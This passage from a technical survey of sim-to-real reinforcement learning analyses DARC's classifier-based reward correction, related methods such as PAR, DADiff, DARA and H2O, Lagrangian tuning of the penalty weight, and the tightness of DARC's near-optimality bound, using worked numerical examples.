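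That penalty is probably more useful for so small an error, but it is not the correction in the theorem. If the joint were wrong by 0.1 radians, almost six degrees, the penalty would still be only 0.005 per step, and a policy could rely on the error while losing very little reward.

### Why the classifiers need the action

*Mutual Alignment Transfer Learning*, or MATL (Wulfmeier, Posner and Abbeel, 2017), rewarded policies for making the two domains hard to tell apart before DARC did. It trains one policy in the simulator and another on the robot. A classifier learns to tell which system a sequence of states came from, and both policies earn extra reward for confusing it. The simulator's policy learns much faster, so the extra reward draws the robot's policy towards states that a more competent policy visits. The tests used a second simulation in place of a real robot.

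MATL's classifier receives single states on simple tasks and pairs of states four steps apart on walking tasks, but never actions. Eysenbach and colleagues built a grid world to show why this matters. In one square, "up" and "down" have opposite effects in the two domains. A random policy collects the data and chooses "up" as often as "down", so the agent leaves the square upwards as often as downwards in both domains. The distribution of s' given s is therefore the same, and a classifier that doesn't receive the action can't tell the domains apart. Once the action is included, the distributions don't overlap, because "up" leads to opposite squares. DARC succeeded in 80% of trials and MATL in none.

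The grid world removes MATL's signal by design, so the 0% is weak evidence of how MATL does elsewhere. When a policy nearly always takes the same action in a given state, the state largely reveals the action, and leaving the action out should do less harm. But an entropy bonus deliberately encourages random actions, and DARC also beat MATL on all four larger robot tasks.

### Penalties learned from target data alone

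Two later methods drop the classifiers and learn only from target transitions. Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation by Capturing Representation Mismatch*, introduce PAR, which trains two encoders, networks that turn their input into a list of numbers. The encoder f takes a state, and the encoder g takes the encoded state and an action. Training on target data makes g(f(s), a) match f(s'), so that g predicts the encoded next state under the real dynamics. Each simulated transition then gets the reward

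r − β · [g(f(s), a) − f(s')]²,

where β is a weight chosen by hand. If the simulator moves the robot somewhere that reality would not, the prediction misses and the reward drops.

Unlike Δr, this penalty depends on distance and never turns into a bonus. It works well when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, the prediction has some error even if the simulator is perfect. Suppose the encoder gives 1 when the foot holds and 0 when it slips. On the real floor, the foot holds in 80% of long strides, so the best prediction is 0.8. If the foot holds 90% of the time in the flawed simulator, the average squared error there is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.10, compared with 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 in a perfect simulator. The perfect simulator gets the larger penalty because its outcomes vary more.

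Lyu and colleagues assume a one-to-one mapping between state-action pairs and their representations. In *DADIFF*, Chen, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption may fail when the dynamics are random, and they propose a penalty based on a *diffusion model*. Such a model generates a sample, here a next state, by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it in each of K steps. Its learned component is a network that estimates the noise in a partly noisy sample.

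DADiff trains this network, ε_tar, on target transitions. To score a simulated transition, it adds known noise ε to s' and measures how badly the network recovers that noise:

d(s, a, s') = Σ_{k=1}^{K} β_k / [2(1 − ᾱ_{k−1}) α_k] · ‖ε − ε_tar(√ᾱ_k · s' + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε, s, a, k)‖².

Here β_k is the amount of noise added at step k, α_k = 1 − β_k, and ᾱ_k is the product of α_1 to α_k. The weights come from the KL divergence between the denoising steps of the two domains. As written, the first weight divides by zero because ᾱ_0 = 1, so a working program has to drop or adjust that term. The new reward is r − λd. In the parameter study, performance improved up to K = 100 and declined at K = 200.

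Chen and colleagues compared the methods under random dynamics by adding noise to the actions of two simulated robots. On a walker with a damaged foot, PAR's return fell by 45% at the highest noise level and DADiff's by 6%. At the middle level, DADiff lost more, 17% against PAR's 4%. Returns on this task varied widely between the five training runs, with standard deviations from about 460 to 1,070 on averages of 1,600 to 3,400. Results were more consistent on the hopper, a one-legged robot, where PAR lost 8% to 11% at every noise level and DADiff never lost more than 3%.

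PAR seems to be the more fragile of the two, but DADiff has a similar problem. Its derivation compares the noise estimates of two networks, one for each domain. The practical formula replaces the source network's estimate with the true noise ε, on the grounds that the two must agree, but they agree exactly only when s and a determine s'. If one coordinate of s' is Gaussian with variance v, even the best possible network has an average squared error of ᾱ_k v / (ᾱ_k v + 1 − ᾱ_k) in estimating that coordinate's noise, so even a perfect simulator incurs a penalty.

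Both methods measure how poorly a simulated outcome fits the real dynamics, but they don't subtract how poorly it fits the simulator's own dynamics, as the term −log p_S does in Δr. Without this term, the correction penalizes randomness as well as mismatch, so the policy will tend to avoid actions with uncertain outcomes even where the simulator is right.

### When one side is only a fixed dataset

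DARC can run its current policy in both domains, but often the only real data is a log recorded earlier, and sometimes the simulated data is too. Learning from a log, called *offline* reinforcement learning, is difficult because the algorithm has to judge actions the log doesn't contain. Offline methods therefore keep the policy near the recorded actions or deliberately underestimate the value of other actions.

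In *DARA*, Liu, Zhang and Wang (2022) extend the correction to the case where the source and target data are both logged. They train the same two classifiers on the two datasets, correct the source rewards once, and pass all the data to an existing offline algorithm. Their Δr has the opposite sign, but they subtract it, so the effect is the same. As in DARC, the target data needs no rewards. It included none in a test on a real four-legged robot, where policies trained with the correction still walked further than those trained without it.

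The analysis assumes deterministic dynamics, because a finite log cannot determine random dynamics exactly. Under that assumption, the exact correction for any recorded source transition is either zero or minus infinity. In practice, the classifiers produce moderate penalties because the networks are smooth and the data are limited, so the size of these penalties has no clear meaning in the theory.

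A fixed target log also removes a safeguard. In DARC, when the policy moves into a new region, the robot usually goes there too and collects real examples. With a fixed log, both classifiers will be almost certain that anything in the new region is simulated. Δr is then the difference between two extreme log-odds, so small errors in the probabilities cause large errors in Δr. If the true probability of "real" is 0.001 and one classifier outputs 0.0001, the correction is off by 2.3.

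Xia, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also argue that one classifier for the whole state space is hard to train on little target data. They group transitions with similar next states and train a small classifier on the states and actions in each group, adjusting for the proportions of source and target data. But within a group, a given action can still be more common in one log than in the other. If one log has more short strides, for example, that imbalance should affect the estimate, just as it did without DARC's second classifier.

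H2O, which Haoyi Niu and colleagues published in 2022, covers the case where both a live simulator and logged real data are available. According to *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (2025), H2O computes the ratio p_T / p_S from the same two classifiers, but multiplies the critic's squared error on each simulated transition by this ratio instead of adding the ratio's logarithm to the reward.

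Weighting gives a different answer to the shortcut problem, where the success rate is 0.9 in simulation and 0.1 in the real domain. A simulated success gets a weight of 1/9 and a simulated failure a weight of 9. The weighted average reward is 0.9 × (1/9) × 10 + 0.1 × 9 × 0 = 1, which is the shortcut's true value, whereas DARC's corrected value was 7.24. With exact ratios, weighting evaluates actions under the real dynamics and does not favor risky actions.

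Weighting makes the estimate unstable. If the simulated shortcut succeeded 99% of the time, each rare failure would need a weight of 90, and the estimate would depend on a handful of samples. Eysenbach and colleagues tried weighting by exp(Δr) and found that it performed poorly. H2O also includes a term that holds down the estimated values of actions. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024) describes the combined effect as lowering or raising the values of simulated data according to the dynamics gap. H2O's successor, *H2O+* (2023), lists over-conservative values among H2O's drawbacks, along with the resources needed to estimate the gap explicitly and the error in that estimate.

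Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection in *MOBODY*, that methods which penalise or discard mismatched source transitions train the policy mostly where the two domains agree. If the best behaviour in the real domain lies elsewhere, the policy never explores it, because correcting the reward cannot reveal what would really happen there. They add that DARA's correction can become ill-defined when the two domains share almost no outcomes.

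MOBODY instead learns the target dynamics. With only 5,000 real transitions against a million simulated ones, a model trained on the real data alone is poor, so MOBODY shares most of its model between the domains and learns separately how each domain responds to actions. The policy then trains partly on transitions that the model generates for the target domain. MOBODY scored well above DARA on most tasks, especially where the dynamics differed most.

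The objection is sound, and it applies to DARC too. Although DARC collects real data, it does so with a policy that the correction has already steered away from mismatched regions. MOBODY also has the original problem, because its learned model is a new simulator with its own errors. Guo, Yang and colleagues train seven versions of the model and subtract a penalty where its predictions are uncertain, and they still apply DARA's correction to the source data.

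### How estimation errors add up

The 2020 theorem assumes that the reward correction is exact and that the policy exactly maximises the corrected reward. It does not include the classifiers, the noise or the size of the target buffer.

For a table of counts, the size of the errors can be calculated with ordinary statistics. With the fifty real long strides in the example above, the estimated correction for a slip is 0.69, with a standard error of 0.30. The average correction for the long stride is −0.037, with a standard error of about 0.035, which is nearly as large as the correction itself. Reducing that error to a tenth of the correction would take about 4,600 real long strides from the same state. Neural networks need fewer examples per state because they generalize from similar states, but they aren't guaranteed to generalize correctly.

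Let δ be the largest error in the average correction at any state and action. Over an episode of H steps, the estimate of a policy's mismatch penalty D(π) can be wrong by up to Hδ. The estimated objective can therefore be too high by Hδ for the chosen policy and too low by Hδ for the best one, so the chosen policy can fall short of the maximum of J_S(π) − D(π) by up to 2Hδ. With H = 100 and δ = 0.035, that is 7 points out of a possible 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. This loss grows linearly with H, more slowly than the quadratic growth in the simulation lemma.

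The effect on the guarantee for the real domain is worse. The proof bounds the total variation between a policy's simulated and real episodes by √(D(π)/2). If the estimated mismatch cost is zero, the true cost could still be Hδ = 3.5. The bound would then be √(3.5/2) ≈ 1.32, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. Limiting the total variation to 0.1 requires Hδ to be at most 0.02, and therefore δ to be at most 0.0002. By the same statistics, that would take about 1.6 million real long strides from one state.

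These are worst cases, in which every error has the same sign. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and their total would grow roughly with √H, to about 0.35 instead of 3.5. But training does not sample the errors at random, because a policy that maximises the corrected reward will favour places where the classifiers underestimate the mismatch, just as a policy trained on the plain reward favours places where the simulator is wrong in its favour.

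Some of the later theory includes a term for error. For a version of DARA that learns models of both domains, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the real return that subtracts, at every step, the target model's error u(s, a) multiplied by γ/(1 − γ) and by the largest one-step reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. If γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 times the largest one-step reward. In practice, they replace u with the spread of the learned models' predictions and take the correction from the classifiers, whose error u does not cover. Xia and colleagues include a term in their theorem for the loss from learning offline, but they take the size of that loss as given instead of deriving it from the number of samples.

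DARC's best protection against estimation errors is the real data it keeps collecting. If the policy starts to rely on a mismatch between the simulator and reality that the classifiers have missed, the robot will probably try the same behavior in the real domain, and DARC adds the outcome to the target buffer. If the failure doesn't disable the robot, the classifiers can then learn from it.

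## Why does correcting the reward amount to restricting the policies?

The simulation lemma requires the simulator to be accurate everywhere because training might produce any policy. DARC's correction restricts which policies training can produce. Eysenbach and colleagues define the *no-exploit set* as all policies whose mismatch cost D(π) is at most ε, the *mismatch budget*. According to their Lemma B.1, for some ε, maximising J_S(π) − D(π) over all policies gives the same policy as maximising J_S(π) alone over the no-exploit set.

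In the shortcut example, only the shortcut has any mismatch, and each attempt adds 1.758 *nats* (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). The no-exploit set for a given ε therefore contains exactly the policies that take the shortcut with probability at most ε/1.758. DARC's policy takes it in 78% of episodes, for an average mismatch of 1.36 nats, so setting ε = 1.36 gives the set of all policies that take the shortcut at most 78% of the time. J_S rises with the probability of taking the shortcut until that probability reaches 95%, so the policy in the set with the highest J_S takes it 78% of the time.

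### The proof

Eysenbach and colleagues say only that the lemma follows from the KKT conditions, the standard equations for a constrained optimum. A direct argument is short and assumes less. Let π_DARC be the policy that maximises J_S(π) − D(π), and set ε = D(π_DARC). Suppose some policy π in the resulting no-exploit set had a higher J_S. Its mismatch cost is no larger than that of π_DARC, so

J_S(π) − D(π) > J_S(π_DARC) − D(π_DARC).

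That contradicts the choice of π_DARC, so no policy in the set has a higher simulated return. A policy in the set that tied with π_DARC would also maximise the corrected objective, but with the entropy bonus that objective has only one maximiser, apart from its behaviour in states it never reaches.

The argument holds whatever D measures. If the penalty were battery use, training would give the best policy among those that use no more battery than it does. The argument also holds when the policies are limited to those that a particular neural network can represent, and a similar result holds when training is imperfect. If the trained policy falls short of the best corrected objective by κ, no policy with an equal or lower mismatch cost can beat its J_S by more than κ. The mismatch cost is special because a small D keeps a policy's simulated and real returns close together.

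The proof also shows that ε is the mismatch cost of the trained policy, so its value isn't known before training. The same settings could produce ε = 0.03 on one task and ε = 30 on another. A guarantee stated in terms of ε therefore can't be evaluated until training ends, and even then the engineer has only the classifiers' estimate of ε.

The name "no-exploit" overstates what such a set excludes, since at ε = 1.36 it includes policies that rely on the simulator's error most of the time. The budget is also an average over episodes, so a policy can stay within a budget of 0.1 by accumulating 10 nats in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest. And the budget covers the whole episode, however long, so although a long stride on the slippery floor adds only 0.037 nats, 28 of them exceed a budget of 1.

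### What the penalty weight does to the shortcut

If the correction is weighted by λ, training maximises J_S(π) − λD(π). DARC uses λ = 1, but the proof works for any positive λ. In the shortcut example, the corrected values of the two routes differ by 3 − 1.758λ, and the best policy takes the shortcut with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.758λ − 3)).

| λ | Probability of shortcut | D, and so ε (nats) | J_S | Mean simulated reward | Mean real reward |
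|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 1.67 | 9.05 | 8.86 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.776 | 1.36 | 8.86 | 8.33 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 0.374 | 0.66 | 7.78 | 7.12 | 4.13 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 6.14 | 6.05 | 5.91 |

With no correction, the policy's reward is 7.6 higher in the simulator than in the real domain. At λ = 4 the gap is 0.14, and the real reward is close to the 5.97 that the target optimum earns. At λ ≈ 4.55 the trained policy is the target optimum. At larger λ it takes the shortcut less often than the target optimum does, though the loss in this example is tiny.

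In general, raising λ never increases the trained policy's mismatch D or its J_S. To see this for D, we can compare the best policies for two different weights. Each policy scores at least as well as the other at its own weight, and adding the two inequalities shows that the policy trained with the larger weight can't have the larger D. The real return can rise or fall as λ increases, so its steady rise in the table is specific to this example.

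In a deterministic world, every positive λ gives the same policy. In the grid world, walking through the obstacle incurs a penalty of infinitely many nats and walking around it incurs none, so every finite budget allows the same set of policies. With learned classifiers the penalty is finite, so the value of λ matters.

### From a chosen budget to a weight

An engineer would probably prefer to choose the budget ε and work out the weight λ from it. The direct proof doesn't help, because it starts from a trained policy and derives the budget from that. The converse requires every budget to have a matching weight, which is false for some collections of policies.

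Suppose there are only three policies, A, B and C, with mismatches of 0, 0.5 and 1 and simulated returns of 6, 6.5 and 9. If we limit the mismatch to 0.5, the best allowed policy is B. But no penalty weight λ selects B, because its penalised score, 6.5 − 0.5λ, is higher than A's only if λ is below 1 and higher than C's only if λ is above 5.

Randomising between policies removes the problem, because choosing A or C by coin toss at the start of each episode gives the same average mismatch as B, 0.5, but an average return of 7.5 (leaving entropy aside). B is then no longer the best choice for that budget. If every such mixture is available, the highest return is a concave function of the budget. A line that touches its graph from above at the chosen budget has slope λ, which is the extra simulated return per additional nat of mismatch allowed.

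The full set of policies does contain every such mixture, though this is hard to see from the action probabilities. The chance of reaching a state at step ten depends on the product of nine earlier choices, so returns are not a simple function of those probabilities. The usual approach is to describe a policy by its *state-action frequencies*, the expected number of times per episode that it takes each action in each state. Total reward and mismatch cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, give the rest of the argument for tasks with discounted rewards:

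- The frequencies that policies can produce form a convex set, because the only requirement is that visits to each state match the flow into it. An average of two policies' frequencies therefore belongs to some single policy.
- The entropy bonus is a concave function of the frequencies, so J_S is concave too.
- If some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, which is *Slater's condition*, the constrained problem and the best penalised problem have the same optimal value (*strong duality*).

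The same argument applies to episodes of H steps if the state includes the step number. It requires first removing actions with infinite mismatch, which no policy within a finite budget could use anyway.

Neural networks can't represent every policy, so the argument holds only approximately for them. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, show that a flexible enough network can make the loss as small as desired. Their result assumes that training finds the best policy for each weight, which may not happen in practice.

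Strong duality alone doesn't guarantee that the right weight leads to the right policy. Without the entropy bonus, the best policy in the shortcut example always takes the shortcut when λ is below 1.707 and never takes it when λ is above that. But with a budget of 0.66 nats, the best policy takes it 37% of the time. At λ = 1.707, all policies score the same, so training won't necessarily find that one.

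*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a monitoring task. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place. Every choice of weights either makes the agent neglect a region or makes all policies equally good. An entropy bonus avoids such ties, because the penalised problem then has a single best policy that changes smoothly with λ.

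With the bonus, each budget between 0 and 1.67 nats in the shortcut example has its own weight, such as λ ≈ 3.30 for a budget of 0.1. A budget above 1.67 has no effect because even the uncorrected policy stays within it, so the matching weight is 0. A budget of 0 fails Slater's condition, and no finite weight achieves it because the policy still takes the shortcut occasionally. In the archery example, every shot uses about 9.4 nats, so a budget excludes every policy if it is smaller than that and none if it is larger.

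### What a tight budget costs

A small budget makes simulated returns trustworthy, but it can also rule out good behaviour that the simulator gets slightly wrong. Suppose the shortcut succeeds with probability 0.9 in the simulator and 0.7 in reality. Its mean real reward is then 7, compared with 6 for the long way. Each attempt uses 0.116 nats of the budget. A budget of 0.02, which limits the total variation between simulated and real episodes to 0.1, allows the shortcut in only 17% of episodes. The mean real reward is therefore 6.17, whereas a policy trained without correction would earn 6.95. The correction does reduce the simulator's overestimate of the reward, from 1.9 to 0.34.

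Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, observed a similar trade-off on a real robot hand. They trained policies in simulation with a penalty for straying from a *base policy*, which had learned from real demonstrations and succeeded in 30% of real attempts. Of the five penalty weights they tried, 100 led to a dangerous strategy that worked only in simulation, and 100,000 left the policy with the base policy's failures. With a weight of 10,000, the policy succeeded in 60% of real attempts.

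That penalty compares actions rather than dynamics, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about DARC. Yu and colleagues argue that the trade-off comes from penalising distance from the base policy at all. Their own method, which reached 100% on the same task, restricts the policy to actions that the base policy can generate, or ones very near them, but doesn't penalise it for choosing some of them far more often than the base policy does. A limit on D is stricter in this respect, because D depends on how often the policy takes a mismatched action as well as on the size of the mismatch.

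### Changing the reward's units changes the set

With λ fixed at 1, the size of the no-exploit set depends on the units of the task reward, because the correction doesn't scale with them. Doubling every reward in the original shortcut example makes the trained policy take the shortcut in 98.6% of episodes, up from 78%, and raises ε from 1.36 to 1.73. Dividing the original rewards by ten lowers the shortcut rate to 19% and ε to 0.33.

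Multiplying the reward by k has the same effect as dividing both λ and the weight on the entropy bonus by k. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states the entropy part in a footnote, which says that the reward scale is the reciprocal of the *temperature*, the usual name for the entropy weight. Dividing the rewards by ten therefore multiplies the entropy weight by ten as well as λ, so it is not the same as setting λ = 10. With λ = 10 and the original rewards, the policy would take the shortcut less than once in a million episodes, because the penalty would grow without a matching increase in the entropy bonus.

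Software that rescales rewards during training will also change the set of allowed policies. Fixing ε avoids this because a budget of 0.1 nats allows the same policies whatever the units of reward. The entropy bonus can still affect which of those policies is best.

### Tuning the weight to meet a budget

Because D never rises as λ rises, a simple search can find the weight for a chosen budget. Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2021), in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, show that bisection works well when there is only one constraint. They also show that, for any policy π₀ strictly within the budget, the weight is at most the best allowed J_S minus J_S(π₀), all divided by ε − D(π₀).

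For the shortcut with ε = 0.1, let π₀ always take the long way, which has J_S = 6 and no mismatch. The best allowed J_S can't exceed the uncorrected maximum of 9.05, so λ lies between 0 and 30.5. Halving this interval ten times locates λ to within 0.03, but each halving requires a complete training run.

The more common approach adjusts λ gradually. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the policy's mismatch cost with the budget and sets

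λ ← max(0, λ + β(D(π) − ε)),

where β is a step size. If the policy is over budget the weight rises, and if it is under budget the weight falls. This is gradient descent on the *dual function*, the best penalised score as a function of λ, whose slope is ε − D. With ε = 0.1 and β = 1, the weight in the shortcut example goes from 1 to 2.26, 2.64 and 2.83, and eventually settles at 3.30.

This still assumes that the policy is fully trained at every step. In practice, most algorithms update the policy and the weight together, and each can keep changing in response to the other. Lu and colleagues show this on a problem with two actions, where the best policy chooses one of them 30% of the time. A standard method kept oscillating, so its final policy depended on when training stopped. Their own method, which adds an entropy bonus and shrinks the weight slightly at every update, converged. Its guarantees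 cover small problems and a simple class of policies, but not neural networks.

Other papers change the rule for updating λ. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) adjusts λ with a standard engineering controller, much as a thermostat adjusts heating, with the budget as the temperature setting. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a running estimate of disturbances so that the rule needs less manual tuning.

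Oscillation matters more for DARC than it would for training purely in simulation. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) notes that updating the policy and the weight together guarantees the constraint only at convergence. DARC collects data by running partly trained policies on the real robot, and some of these may violate the constraint by a wide margin.

These methods limit quantities such as safety costs, not the mismatch between two domains. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest adjusting the weight on Δr according to how much the policy is exploiting the simulator, but leave this to future work. It should be easy to add, since *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) already tunes the entropy weight in a similar way, by setting a minimum entropy and learning the weight that achieves it. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same for a penalty on overestimated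 values, after finding that fixed weights made performance fragile. If both the entropy weight and λ change during DARC's training, though, a change in the entropy weight will also change which λ meets the budget.

A harder problem is that the algorithm has only the classifiers' estimate of D(π). If the classifiers miss a mismatch that the policy exploits, the estimate may be well below the budget when the true D(π) is far above it. The update rule then lowers λ, which weakens the penalty on the mismatches the classifiers did find. A fixed weight would at least keep that penalty unchanged.

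## What does the near-optimality theorem prove, and how strong is its bound?

Let π_DARC be the policy that maximises the corrected objective J_S(π) − D(π), and let ε be its mismatch cost. In their Theorem 4.1, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that if the target optimum π* belongs to the no-exploit set for this ε, then

J_T(π_DARC) ≥ J_T(π*) − 4R_max √(ε/2).

Here R_max is the largest entropy-regularised return of any trajectory. The paper words its assumption about π* differently, but the proof uses the fact that π* is in the set. The policy is therefore near-optimal in the target with tolerance η = 4R_max √(ε/2), and whether this guarantee is useful depends on how small ε is.

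The proof follows the same steps as the argument from the simulation lemma. It bounds how much one policy's return can change between the domains, then applies that bound to two policies. But its bound depends only on the mismatch that the policy encounters, rather than on the worst mismatch anywhere in the simulator, as in the simulation lemma.

### Why mismatch adds up over an episode

Fix a policy π, and write P_S(τ) and P_T(τ) for the probabilities that it produces trajectory τ in the source and in the target. Each is a product of the starting probability, the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Only the transition probabilities differ between the domains, so everything else cancels in the ratio:

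log [P_S(τ) / P_T(τ)] = Σ log (p_S / p_T),

where the sum runs over the transitions in τ, and p_S and p_T are the probabilities of each transition in the two domains.

Averaging the left side over source episodes gives the KL divergence between whole trajectories. Averaging the right side gives the expected sum of the one-step divergences, which is D(π). The two are equal, so limiting D(π) also limits how different entire episodes can be.

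*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves the counterpart of this identity for two policies in the same environment. The dynamics cancel, and the divergences between the policies' action choices add up. If the two domains also had different starting distributions, the divergence between those distributions would add one more term to the sum, as in the Markov chain version in *Policy evaluation from a single path* (2022).

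Unlike KL divergence, total variation does not simply add across independent strides. For one long stride of the walking robot, the total variation is 0.1 and the KL divergence is 0.037. For two independent long strides, the KL divergence doubles to 0.073, but the total variation is only 0.17. The proof therefore uses KL divergence throughout and converts to total variation at the end.

### The proof

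The first step is Lemma B.2, which compares one policy's returns in the two domains. Take any π in the no-exploit set, and let R(τ) be the entropy-regularised return of trajectory τ. Then

J_S(π) − J_T(π) = Σ_τ [P_S(τ) − P_T(τ)] · R(τ).

By Hölder's inequality, this sum is at most the largest value of |R(τ)| times the sum of the absolute differences |P_S(τ) − P_T(τ)|. The second factor is twice the total variation between the two trajectory distributions. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation between any two distributions by √(KL/2), and here the KL divergence is D(π), which is at most ε. Therefore

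|J_S(π) − J_T(π)| ≤ 2R_max √(ε/2).

The second step compares π_DARC and π* in the source. Correcting the reward amounts to restricting the policies to the set, so π_DARC has the highest J_S of any policy in it. The target optimum π* is also in the set, so J_S(π_DARC) ≥ J_S(π*).

The third step chains these inequalities, using the lemma once for each policy:

J_T(π_DARC) ≥ J_S(π_DARC) − 2R_max √(ε/2)

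≥ J_S(π*) − 2R_max √(ε/2)

≥ J_T(π*) − 4R_max √(ε/2).

The same proof works for any positive penalty weight λ, with ε equal to the mismatch cost of the policy which that weight produces.

### How small the mismatch has to be

If returns lie between 0 and R_max, no policy's return can be more than R_max below the optimum. The bound reaches R_max when √(ε/2) = 1/4, or ε = 1/8 nat, so for larger ε the theorem is still true but adds no information.

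That eighth of a nat has to cover the whole episode. Singh's test episodes last 1,000 steps, which leaves 0.000125 nats per step. Suppose the next state is a single number with Gaussian noise, and the simulator gets the noise right but the mean wrong by d standard deviations. The KL divergence per step is then d²/2, so an error of d = 0.0158, about 1.6% of a standard deviation, at every step uses up the whole eighth of a nat. The divergences also add up across independent coordinates. With 111 of them, as many as the simulated ant has, the limit falls to 0.15% of a standard deviation for each.

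A useful guarantee has much stricter requirements. Limiting the permitted loss to 5% of R_max requires an ε of about 0.0003, so d has to be below 0.08% of a standard deviation. Just measuring the real mean that precisely (to within one standard error) would take 1.6 million steps, or about nine hours at ANYmal's 50 commands a second.

The limit is so strict that the theorem guarantees something only when a complete recording of the robot's behaviour barely helps to tell simulation from reality. At ε = 1/8, Pinsker's inequality caps the total variation between simulated and real episodes at 1/4. If the two domains are equally likely beforehand, an ideal observer who watches one full episode can then name the right domain at most 62.5% of the time.

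The simulation lemma is even stricter for errors of this kind. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ignoring the entropy bonus, its bound on the trained policy's loss becomes vacuous at a shift of about 0.25% of a standard deviation. Lobel and Parr's sharper version becomes vacuous at about 0.4%. The theorem tolerates larger shifts because small errors hidden in noise are hard to detect. Its bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the simulation lemma's bound, as a fraction of the maximum return, grows in proportion to the number of steps.

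*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that further progress has to come from the learning objective, since the simulation lemma cannot be tightened further. DARC fits that description in one respect, because it changes the objective so that only the mismatch along the policy's own path matters.

### The bound in the shortcut example

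In the example of the robot's unreliable shortcut, the total reward in an episode is at most 10. The entropy bonus for a choice between two routes is at most ln 2, so R_max is 10.69.

With λ = 1, ε is 1.36. The target optimum has a mismatch cost of 0.012, so it is well inside the no-exploit set and the theorem applies. The permitted loss is 4 × 10.69 × √(1.36/2) ≈ 35, more than three times the largest possible return. The policy's actual loss in J_T is 3.35, more than half of what the target optimum achieves, so a policy can be bad even when all the theorem's conditions hold.

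With λ = 4, ε falls to 0.031 and the bound on the loss falls to 5.30, about half of R_max. The actual loss is 0.006, nearly 900 times smaller. Splitting the loss into the three differences that the proof bounds shows where this gap comes from.

| Difference | Actual value | Bound in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| J_T(π*) − J_S(π*) | −0.054 | 2.65 |
| J_S(π*) − J_S(π_DARC) | −0.080 | 0 |
| J_S(π_DARC) − J_T(π_DARC) | 0.140 | 2.65 |
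| Total loss | 0.006 | 5.30 |

The proof allows for the worst case, in which the simulator underestimates π* and overestimates the trained policy, each by as much as possible. In this example, the simulator overestimates both policies because its only error is to overestimate the shortcut. The two errors therefore partly cancel, and the trained policy's advantage over π* in the simulator offsets most of the remaining error.

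Raising λ further doesn't give a strong guarantee. At λ ≈ 4.55, where the trained policy is the target optimum, the theorem still permits a loss of 3.28. At any larger λ, the target optimum has a higher mismatch cost than the trained policy, so it is no longer in the no-exploit set and the theorem doesn't apply. Whatever the value of λ, the theorem can't guarantee a loss below 4R_max √(D(π*)/2), which is positive whenever the target optimum π* has any mismatch.

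### Which constants can be tightened

Half of the published constant is unnecessary. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use a standard fact in a similar proof: if a quantity always lies between 0 and M, its averages under two distributions differ by at most M times their total variation. To see why, subtract M/2 from the quantity. Both averages fall by the same amount, so their difference doesn't change, but the largest absolute value is now M/2 instead of M. Applied to Lemma B.2, this gives

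|J_S(π) − J_T(π)| ≤ R_max √(ε/2),

and a permitted loss of 2R_max √(ε/2) in the theorem. The bound then becomes empty at half a nat instead of an eighth, and the Gaussian shift it tolerates over 1,000 steps doubles to 3.2% of a standard deviation. In the shortcut example with λ = 4, the permitted loss falls from 5.30 to 2.65.

The same argument shows that the bound should scale with the range of returns. Adding 100 to the reward of every episode doesn't change the task, but it raises R_max by 100. The problem is worse when every reward is zero or below, as for the archer who loses points for missing, because the largest total reward is then at most zero. Ignoring the entropy bonus, the published formula would then imply no loss, which is false. The proof uses the largest absolute return, so the theorem is correct with that in place of R_max, or with the range and the smaller constant.

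The lemma also gives a minimum for the mismatch when a policy's returns in both domains are known. Guo and colleagues trained DARC on a simulated walker whose target domain had 1.5 times normal gravity. The policy's average return was 4,130 in the source and 257 in the target. If episode returns lie between 0 and 5,000, the sharper lemma implies a mismatch of at least 2 × (3,873/5,000)² ≈ 1.2 nats. That is more than twice the half-nat limit, so even the improved theorem gives no guarantee for this policy.

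Replacing Pinsker's inequality helps less. Its bound on total variation is uninformative when the KL divergence exceeds 2 nats, because the bound is then greater than 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound, √(1 − e^(−KL)), always stays below 1, but according to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), it becomes tighter than Pinsker's only at about 1.6 nats, where the theorem already gives no useful guarantee. For small divergences, *On f-Divergences* (2018) notes that no smaller constant in Pinsker's inequality works for every pair of distributions.

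Pinsker's bound can still be very loose for a particular pair of distributions. For a Gaussian shift spread evenly over an episode, with a KL divergence of an eighth of a nat, the bound is 0.25, close to the true total variation of 0.20. But if the policy takes one badly mismatched action with small probability p, as in the shortcut example, the true total variation is 0.8p, while the bound is proportional to √p. At λ = 4, the true value is 0.014 and the bound is 0.124.

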